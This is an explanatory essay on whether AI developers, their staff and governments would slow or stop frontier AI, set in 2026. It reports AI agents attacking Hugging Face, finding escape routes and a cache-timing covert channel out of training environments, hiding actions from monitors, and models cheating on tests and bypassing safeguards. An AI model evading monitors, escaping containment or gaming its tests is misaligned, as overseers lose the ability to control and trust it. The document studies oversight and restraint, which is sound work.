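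The August pause covered much more than the release of one product. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that immediately after the attack OpenAI also stopped running its best models in its research clusters on any work that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It later resumed some of this work through a more restricted route. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) adds that OpenAI delayed its largest run while it prepared a new version of its safety framework.

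Outsiders had little chance to judge whether OpenAI was ready to restart. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) pointed out that nobody could say whether the new measures were adequate until OpenAI published a full account of the attack. OpenAI published that account on 26 August, after the two-week pause ended and two days before the largest run began.

### How the September pause ended

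OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, but didn't announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For those three weeks, anyone relying on OpenAI's public statements would have thought training was still paused.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of the places where it trains models. It had already cut most of the internet connections after the Hugging Face attack, keeping a few for tasks such as logging. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found flaws in almost every remaining service. They also found a way to pass messages by changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load.

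OpenAI fixed the flaws and restarted training without live internet access. Agents now practise on stored copies of web pages. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, OpenAI will keep the restriction until better safeguards justify lifting it, but hasn't said which safeguards.

OpenAI used the pause to search for weaknesses, found serious ones and accepted a lasting restriction on how it trains. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company saying it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That doesn't rule out routes that are harder to exploit, and OpenAI chose the standard and judged for itself whether it had met it. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could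 have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this when they published.

Most of the September repairs also concerned the model's containment. Closing the escape routes a model has found doesn't stop it from looking for others. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concedes that the company can't yet fully rely on its models' alignment during training and so depends heavily on containment. To address the models' behaviour, OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of good conduct throughout training, as well as safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for its next use. The clearest sign that these requirements can stop a model is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved because of its behaviour in internal tests, according to a Reuters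 report citing the *Wall Street Journal*.

### Would catching a model be enough?

In 2024, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, doubted that even dramatic evidence would make a developer stop. In his post *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?*, he imagined a company whose models do most of its research, and which catches one of them trying to get around its controls. This would look conclusive to worried staff, but their colleagues could answer that models do strange things all the time, that this one was probably imitating stories about rogue AI, and that a single case proves little. With rivals close behind and an extremely valuable model at stake, the company might train the model not to do it again and carry on, without knowing whether the training had removed the motive or taught the model to hide it better.

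Two years later, OpenAI caught its models doing things of this kind. Its first response, in June, fitted his prediction well, since staff investigated an alert about the agents and let the evaluation continue. Later responses fitted it less well. In the July case in the table, OpenAI gave staff limited access to a model that could work for long periods and had helped to disprove a well-known conjecture in geometry. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, reports that monitoring revealed behaviour earlier tests had missed. OpenAI withdrew the model, studied what had gone wrong, wrote new evaluations based on the failures and then let some staff use the model again.

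So catching a model made its developer stop at least three times, which is more than you would expect from a strong reading of Shlegeris's argument. OpenAI then found the immediate cause, fixed it and resumed within weeks, which is closer to what he expected.

The September case is a better test of his argument than the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face was an outside victim that had already disclosed the attack, so OpenAI could hardly have continued as before. In September the agent only reached a chatbot, and OpenAI stopped anyway. But OpenAI was under intense scrutiny, and a company that nobody was watching might have been less careful.

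Shlegeris's scenario also differs from 2026 in ways that make stopping harder. METR's investigation suggested that the Hugging Face agents were mostly trying to learn how the evaluation would score them, which gave some support to the people who favoured a mild explanation. In Shlegeris's scenario, the model might be working against the company while also doing most of the company's research. A company that still relies on human researchers loses 11 days of experiments in an 11-day pause, but one that relies on its models would have to stop almost everything, including much of the safety research needed to end the pause.

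### A 14-day wait

In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed a way to slow down before something goes wrong. Lotz reports that Anthropic's rule for itself is to wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. The wait is meant to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Such self-improvement is "full" when no human takes part.

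How much this slows a developer depends on how fast it was already going. If the whole wait is added to the time needed for each generation of models, the effect is:

| Time per generation without the wait | With the wait | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | about 6½ months | 8% |
| 1 month | about 6 weeks | 47% |
| 1 week | 3 weeks | 200% |

The 14-day wait slows development only slightly at present. It would become a significant constraint if models began to produce their successors in weeks, since a developer that kept to it could produce at most 26 generations a year. The wait adds at most 14 days per generation, and may add less because staff can keep working with the previous model.

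The rule has several limits. Anthropic can still train the model and immediately use it for work that isn't meant to improve capabilities. Anthropic also decides which models advance the frontier, and a company that improved its model by 2% a week might never decide that any one version advanced it. Two weeks is about as long as METR needs to run a model through its existing tasks, which leaves hardly any time to investigate a strange result. For the hypothetical research model with unreadable reasoning, safety staff would have two weeks to ask why they can't follow its work. If they still had no answer, the wait alone wouldn't stop the model from building its successor.

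Amodei presents the rule as an experiment and wants the law to impose limits of this sort on everyone.

### A limit based on perplexity

OpenAI's proposal, from Jakub Pachocki, is that developers across the industry agree on a limit, partly based on perplexity, and promise not to cross it until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The log-perplexity is the average of −ln(p) over the whole text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Raising e to that power gives the perplexity. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, which is the same uncertainty as a choice between two equally likely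 tokens.

OpenAI measures its models' log-perplexity on a sample of its own computer code that it keeps out of their training. Pachocki says that the models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a log-perplexity of about 0.76, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fit a trend to OpenAI's figures and find that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken 2.7 years at the old rate but takes less than five months at the new one.

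The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the possibility that the acceleration is partly an artefact, and OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small.

A limit on perplexity would slow pre-training, where OpenAI has recently made fast gains, but it would barely affect later training. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity, although they are almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from later training and from teaching models to reason step by step. If developers had agreed in 2023 never to go below GPT-4's perplexity, they could have made most of that progress without breaking the agreement.

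The same gap affects the purpose of the limit. Pachocki wants developers to hold back until they have, for example, a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. But OpenAI found that Astra's control over its written reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, so models could become harder to monitor even if their perplexity did not change.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that existing pre-trained models may already be good enough for later training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. They also worry that developers could keep discovering better training methods while a limit was in force and apply them all at once when it rose, or that a thief who had never accepted a limit could steal the methods. If a limit held for a year while research continued at the 2026 rate, lifting it could cause a sudden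 drop of about 0.156, equal to seven years of progress at the earlier rate. Even so, they think the year would have been useful unless the later rush did more harm than the delay did good.

Somebody would also have to measure perplexity fairly. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total score of 70, but one company divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125. The first model's average per token is 0.70 and the second's is 0.56. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive rule would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are. Dividing by the length of the text in bytes would fix this. Deliberate cheating is harder to rule out. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It would assign zero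 probability to any token containing a Z, which makes its perplexity infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick immediately but might miss a subtler one.

Microsoft's AI division has published a score of 0.819 for its own model on OpenAI's sample, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This shows that companies can compare models if they want to, though the comparison was easy for Microsoft because it uses the same tokens as OpenAI. Anthropic hasn't published a score. Mowshowitz suggests that securities law may prevent it from doing so until 14 December because it has just sold shares to the public.

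Pachocki did not name the proposal's first limit, which is its most important number, or a starting date, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and that a cap on computing power would work better. Larsen and colleagues also prefer other plans but would welcome this one if a reasonable third party judged compliance. Their reason is that developers could extend a weak standard later.

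### What did the companies give up?

Amodei's case for continuing rests on what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic builds powerful AI carefully, shows that careful practices are compatible with success, and leads other companies to copy them. For example, when somebody takes a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

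He concedes that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence but also speeds up the whole field. He claims that the company has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission, citing the November delay as the latest example. He calls six weeks substantial, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, because the leading American developers are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind. If Anthropic's lead over its nearest rival were three months, six weeks would be nearly half of it.

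The delay also involved real work. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and is now moving more than 100 others. It says it has fixed over 18,000 security problems. Before adopting a major new training method, it is also checking whether people can still monitor a model trained that way, which is the check the developer in the hypothetical case needed. None of this followed an incident, so Anthropic can't have been reacting to a scandal of its own.

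Other companies have copied some of Anthropic's practices. OpenAI, for example, now allows embedded evaluators, though on narrower terms. But Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause partly because its competitors weren't pausing.

Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company. He adds that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes it had little choice. His main objection is that by racing to build superintelligence in order to lead the race to the top, Anthropic pushes others into both races. He also thinks the "top" it has reached is still badly inadequate. Amodei admits that a company can set a good example from second place, which weakens the case for trying to be first.

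Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is harsher. He thinks Amodei is sincere but puts his business ahead of his concern, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". In Karpf's view, every part of Amodei's September plan would benefit Anthropic, and the company could revise the plan whenever it became inconvenient. He doubts that embedded evaluators would help, because if they earn a fifth of what the people at the next desk earn, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at Enron. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* had similarly warned that going public would weaken the governance that Amodei calls crucial.

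The November delay, which came after Karpf wrote, counts somewhat against him. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and announced the delay 11 days later, when its new shareholders had good reason to dislike it. But Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic told those investors, in a document prepared for them, that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Companies write such documents defensively, so this doesn't prove bad faith, but it does mean that Anthropic hadn't promised its investors a slower pace.

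Critics have a stronger case on the length of the pauses. In September, Amodei argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, because current models give researchers so much to study. Six weeks is between a ninth and a seventeenth of that time. He also wrote that pacing doesn't mean halting training. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total. By 22 November, less than two months after the second pause ended, OpenAI had published a score for GPT-6.2, the successor to the model it had shelved. It had also reported that an unreleased model scored higher.

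In each of these cases, the company that stopped also decided when to start again. Anthropic couldn't decide that in June, when the Trump administration suspended Claude Fable 5 until the company fixed a "jailbreak", a way of getting round the model's safeguards. But an outside body can still set an unreasonable condition. In *AI #173*, thezvi called this one impossible to meet, because a model that can write secure code can also find the flaws in insecure code.

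The pauses show that developers have given something up for safety. They provide much less evidence about whether a developer would hold back if it expected to lose the race by doing so, because no company is known to have lost its place among the leaders by pausing. The November delay also gave rivals no new reason to be afraid. A company might persuade others to stop if it found a serious danger and published the evidence, but if it says only that it has raised its standards, it mostly gives them time to catch up.

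If Anthropic hasn't finished its security and monitoring work by January, it will have to either delay again or lower its standard. METR's staff inside the company may be able to tell the public which it chose.

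## Could the company's own researchers stop it?

A developer's managers can approve a dangerous training run, but somebody still has to prepare the data, write the code and fix whatever breaks. Researchers who object can refuse, resign, organise with colleagues or tell somebody outside the company. If outsiders can't see the model, as with the hypothetical research model with unreadable reasoning, these researchers and their managers may be the only people who know there is a reason to object.

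### The letter that brought back Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the company, and it had no duty to make money for investors, so in principle it was better placed to stop a dangerous project than almost any other board in the industry. Within three days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed it though he was one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman. Altman was back within five days, and three of those four directors left the board.

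The threat to quit was credible because nine in ten employees had made it and Microsoft had assured them of jobs. OpenAI could not have replaced them, and the board could meet their demand immediately.

But the staff used this power to restore a chief executive, not to stop a model. The board barely explained the dismissal and never publicly tied it to a dangerous model, so employees weren't clearly choosing between safety and profit. They also had money at stake, since OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion. A board that tried to halt a dangerous gain could face a similar revolt, especially if it kept its evidence secret.

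### Why it is harder to object alone

If one researcher in a team of 50 refuses a task, the manager gives it to someone else, but the work stops if 45 refuse in the same week. Many of the 45 might refuse only if the others did, and the first to speak up takes the greatest risk.

Money adds to that risk. AI companies pay staff partly in shares that employees come to own only after working there for a set time, so someone who resigns early loses any shares they don't yet own. Those who already own shares have another reason to keep quiet, because alarming news could lower the shares' value.

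Departing OpenAI employees could once lose their vested shares if they refused to sign the company's exit agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, left in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI. His refusal put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

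In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them, because those laws protect people who report illegal acts, and the dangers they feared weren't yet illegal. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board and regulators, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed.

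Retaliation can be hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Sayidali and colleagues argue that this uncertainty itself discourages everyone still working there.

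### Should a worried researcher stay?

The argument for staying is that a careful researcher who leaves could be replaced by a less careful one. Staying also lets a researcher spot a bad result or argue against a bad plan. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has stayed despite putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic is trying its best but does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

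This argument gives researchers no point at which they should leave, because someone less careful would nearly always take the job, whether the risk is 10% or 50%. It also assumes that a careful person changes something by staying, which is more plausible in some jobs than in others. A researcher who works on pre-training helps make the next model more capable even if they lose every argument about safety, while Hubinger's own work is at least aimed at the danger.

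Jacob Coxon worked on pre-training at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He resigned on 8 September 2026 and said he was leaving the industry. He wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." In his thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* printed in Turkish, he argued that many people at OpenAI hadn't fully taken in the risks. He thought people at Anthropic understood the risks well but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly.

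Resigning can make a warning more credible. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, and said he had nothing left to gain from raising the company's value. He still owns shares in OpenAI, according to *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026), but he criticised OpenAI just as harshly. His post had more than 115 million views by the next day.

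However, someone who resigns can no longer see the next model or argue about it. Coxon also told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He was worried about what the pressure to race would do later, so he gave outsiders no specific dangerous gain to investigate. Resignations can also weaken the remaining opposition. If 40 of 100 researchers are worried, and half of them resign and are replaced by people who aren't, only 20 are left to object to the next model.

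Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. Nothing public connects the two events, and Amodei may well have been planning the commitment already. Coxon hoped for a larger change, and urged other researchers to demand different conditions instead of telling themselves the outcome was inevitable. He thought the Hugging Face attack had made an agreement between American companies more feasible.

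### Pacing the Frontier

By then, many of those researchers had already jointly asked Washington for a way to slow AI. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The blogger Simon Willison soon put the number of signatories at 1,324 and noted that they included Amodei and Pachocki.

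The signers ask the US government to back "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately setting the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems work on building better AI. They want governments to be able to slow this work if necessary, and argue that the world currently lacks the means to do so. Fortune (2026) called their language careful and slightly vague.

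In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi points out that the signers of the 2026 letter didn't yet ask for a slowdown. They also asked nothing of their employers and didn't threaten to refuse any work. The 2023 letter had far fewer signatures but put much more pressure on a company, because its signers promised to walk out. Some of the people an employee might have wanted to pressure had also signed the 2026 letter.

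Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives the usual reason for turning to Washington, that any developer would fall behind if it slowed down alone. That is also a reason for staff to organise across companies. If researchers at every leading American developer refused the same kind of training at the same time, none of those companies would fall behind the others. Foreign developers could still catch up, and the researchers would have to trust one another, but they wouldn't need to wait for a treaty.

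### The November reports

On 24 November 2026, Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their newest internal models. Mills's sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers. As a sign of progress, Mills mentions that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem more than 150 years old.

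The sources worried about both hidden reasoning and reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to cheat on its tests, including by bypassing safeguards. More capable models are better at cheating. One researcher expected that models smarter than people would "in fact be able to trick us successfully".

Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Another option under debate was to keep future models inside the companies and perhaps give outsiders access through narrower products for business, science or mathematics. Business Today reports that researchers warned of risks from internal testing and use as well. Several employees felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the dangers were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that the companies would put profit first.

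OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models. The spokesperson added that the hardest safety work was still ahead and that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and mentioned a delay to pre-training.

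The article names none of the worried employees and contains no test data. "Many" could mean dozens of people or thousands, and Mills doesn't report how many would stop training and how many would only stop releases. Some of the sources don't work at either company. A model that is "difficult" to contain might break out of most tests or have broken out of only one. Two dozen sources are good evidence that a serious argument is under way, but they can't show which side is right. In September, Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) had described such warnings as "impossible to validate or appraise".

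Critics say that AI companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that favours them. This may explain some executives' speeches, but it doesn't explain well why staff would complain anonymously about their own executives. On the day Mills's article came out, Anthropic's shares fell below their initial offer price for the first time in premarket trading, according to IBTimes UK. The article may not have caused the fall, but if it affected the price, it probably lowered it.

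Six days later, Anthropic announced that it was delaying its next model. But if this was the delay its spokesperson had already mentioned to Mills, the decision came before the article. Worried staff may still have argued for the delay in private.

Axios followed with a more contested report on 25 November. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* summarises it as saying that a consensus had formed among some Anthropic employees associated with Amodei that people will and should safely hand over authority to superintelligent AI. If many staff believe this, they have less reason to resist a dangerous advance that weakens human control. But "some" employees may be only a small group. Lotz's summary is also milder, since it describes an expectation that humanity will hand over authority safely, not necessarily a wish for it.

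Anthropic disputed the report, and Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he wrote that handing government to AI would be "a terrible idea", and that critics were confusing it with letting AI do particular jobs, such as driving a car. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* also cites his late 2024 prediction that AI systems "will be the leaders" and would order people around. The prediction doesn't strictly contradict his denial, but it helps explain why critics find the report believable. His employees may also hold different views from his.

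### What whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced AI models from punishing certain employees for reporting dangers. The law protects staff who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or colleagues with authority over them or the power to investigate the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53 or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report inside the company, which was one of the 2024 letter's requests.

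This protection wouldn't cover staff who spoke to Axios, because journalists aren't on the list of people they can tell. A pre-training researcher like Coxon might not count as a protected employee. In the hypothetical case of the unreadable research model, a member of the safety staff probably would count, but would need reasonable grounds for thinking that being unable to read the model could lead to a catastrophe. At Anthropic, that person could also talk to METR's team.

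Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025, but it has not passed. It would protect current and former employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company has broken no law and the danger does not meet SB 53's definition of catastrophe. Sayidali and colleagues say it is unclear whether current law would give any protection to a hypothetical OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in and warned a government agency.

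In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September, Grassley tried to pass his own bill in the Senate by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It includes no payment for whistleblowers, whereas the US financial regulator can reward people who report securities fraud. The bill would make speaking up safer, but a researcher with valuable shares would still have a financial reason to keep quiet.

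### When did staff change a decision?

Staff clearly changed the decision to dismiss Altman, and Kokotajlo's refusal, with help from the press, changed OpenAI's exit agreements. In both cases OpenAI would probably have lost more by refusing than by giving way, and nobody asked it to give up a valuable model. No company decision can be traced with confidence to the July statement, Coxon's resignation or the November warnings, though they did get politicians' attention. In February, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) found that the subject hardly registered in the White House and Congress, but after the November article Representative Greg Casar said that Americans deserved to hear directly from the worried employees.

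A better test of staff power would be a group of researchers refusing to work on a particular training run until the company met a safety condition. They may not have long to try it. Anthropic told investors that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September, according to The Straits Times. People still direct much of that work, so the figure overstates how replaceable staff are. But OpenAI gave way in 2023 because it couldn't function without its staff, and researchers will have much less leverage once a model can do their jobs.

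## Would governments stop the project or go along with it?

On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend foreign access to both models. Any foreign person, even inside the United States, would need an export licence to use them (News Anyway, *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks*, 2026). Anthropic called the order disproportionate but switched the models off worldwide (Stanciuc, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, 2026). The department lifted the order 18 days later, and neither side explained which technical changes had satisfied the department (NDTV Profit, *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5*, 2026). In late June, OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's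 request.

So a government has stopped a leading model, quickly and at real cost to its developer. No group of employees has yet done this. But officials learned of the flaw in Fable's safeguards from a partner company, which CNN identified as Amazon, and the order restricted who could use the models. Anthropic's foreign employees lost access, but the reported terms did not prevent its American employees from using Mythos 5 to build a successor.

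The order also was not based on any published standard of danger. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites two legal scholars who call this kind of action "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. A president can also use the power to stop dangerous models against a company he dislikes. In March the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a dispute over military use of its models. The government usually reserves that label for firms tied to foreign adversaries, and a federal judge put its use against Anthropic on hold.

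### Why officials might want AGI built

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a state-led project in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI to reach human level around 2027 and then automate AI research, compressing perhaps a decade of progress into a year. He argued that the resulting superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. He thought no start-up could protect the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which are enough to run a copy) from Chinese spies, and he found it absurd for a company's chief executive to command such a weapon. He predicted that the US government would take charge by 2027 or 2028, probably in partnership with the companies. In his view, a comfortable lead over China would then let the government slow down at the most dangerous stage and spend the time on safety.

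Other writers on AI risk make a similar prediction, but because they expect officials to see AGI as a route to power, as they came to see nuclear weapons, and to want to have it themselves and deny it to others. National security staff would probably notice this before most politicians. State control could begin gently, with a few officials asking each company to keep them informed, while export laws made it unwise to refuse. On this view, state control might be good or bad, because it would mean fewer projects and so fewer chances for a careless one, but would also give a few people enormous power and make the race between countries more hostile.

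Aschenbrenner wants the government to take over the project so that the country can win and still be careful, while the argument from power assumes only ambition. Neither view implies that the government would end the project. The June order is consistent with both, since officials used export law and were worried about who could get the models.

Whether a lead would allow for more caution, as Aschenbrenner hopes, depends on how China reacts. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5 allow the leader a safety level of 0.4. If a state project doubled the lead and changed nothing else, the safety level would rise to 0.8. But if China saw the project as a weapons programme and enmity also doubled, the safety level would be 0.4, the same as before the government took over.

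Fear of China also gives officials a reason to leave the companies alone. In September, President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium, warned about China and said that the companies were responsible for making AI safe (Saunders, 2026, *AIPolitics 29*).

Yet the same administration was willing to let China buy advanced chips. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments. Supporters of such sales argue that they keep Chinese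 companies dependent on American technology. Still, it is odd to help China compete if the race is as important as officials say when they reject limits on AI. Lobbying explains the decisions to reject limits and allow chip sales better than fear of China does, because both suited the industry.

### Why they might hold it back

Wanting to win the AI race can be a reason to stop development. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, thinks China may well be stealing model weights from American companies, which would give it fuller access to the best models than the US government has. An official who believed this would have good reason to forbid further training until the companies could protect the new models from theft, even if the official wasn't worried about losing control of AI.

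Officials also don't want to lose power to a company or a machine. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI adviser until earlier this year, is probably the best-known opponent of strict AI regulation. But in remarks reprinted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he says his biggest worry is a company that trains a superintelligence to think of itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions. He blames Anthropic in particular. An administration that shared his fear could act against one developer while leaving the others alone.

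Voters are the other source of restraint. Wiblin reports that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if development slows. This matches a 2025 Gallup survey in which about 80% of people chose to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development, while 9% chose to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. But the question combined safety with data security, so some people may have been thinking about their privacy. It also didn't specify how much development would slow or mention China.

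Wiblin also cites a finding that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and only 2% too slowly. But a person can be uncomfortable with the pace without wanting any particular law. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters in a November NBC exit poll said "AI and data centers" weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. That majority would include voters angry about a local data centre's effect on electricity prices. Wiblin guesses that AI was only the fourth or fifth most important issue behind the swing to the Democrats.

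The public would clearly accept a politician restraining AI companies, and seems to favour it. But officials would have to decide whether to stop a particular dangerous model when a Chinese company might build the same thing, and none of these questions asks about that.

### A voluntary accord and a quiet testing centre

Trump's main response to the summer's incidents was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred name for AI. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, signed the voluntary accord on 29 September. CNA (2026) reports that officials met the companies on 3 December and agreed on some deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will keep its models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, it is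 to have minimum standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review whether it is complying.

The deadlines are useful because a company that misses one will have to explain why. But each company chooses its own auditor, writes its own minimum standards and draws the committee from its own board, and nobody gains the power to stop a model. When the Associated Press looked into the Accord in November, the administration hadn't said how it would monitor the companies.

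The obvious body to stop the project is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the Commerce Department unit that tests advanced models. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April the White House forced out the center's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the center's parent institute has been acting director since then.

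Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that in June, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while they implemented an executive order on testing. Five months later it still wasn't publishing. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Then two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

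Critics told the Associated Press they fear that the White House will soften or bury findings to please the industry. Others told it that being closer to the president could give the centre more influence and perhaps more money. The second view deserves some weight, because a test result is useless if it never reaches someone who can act on it. OpenAI's warnings in May never did. With a direct line to the White House, results would pass through fewer hands. But as long as the centre publishes nothing, the president's staff can also decide not to act on a warning without facing questions, because nobody else knows about it.

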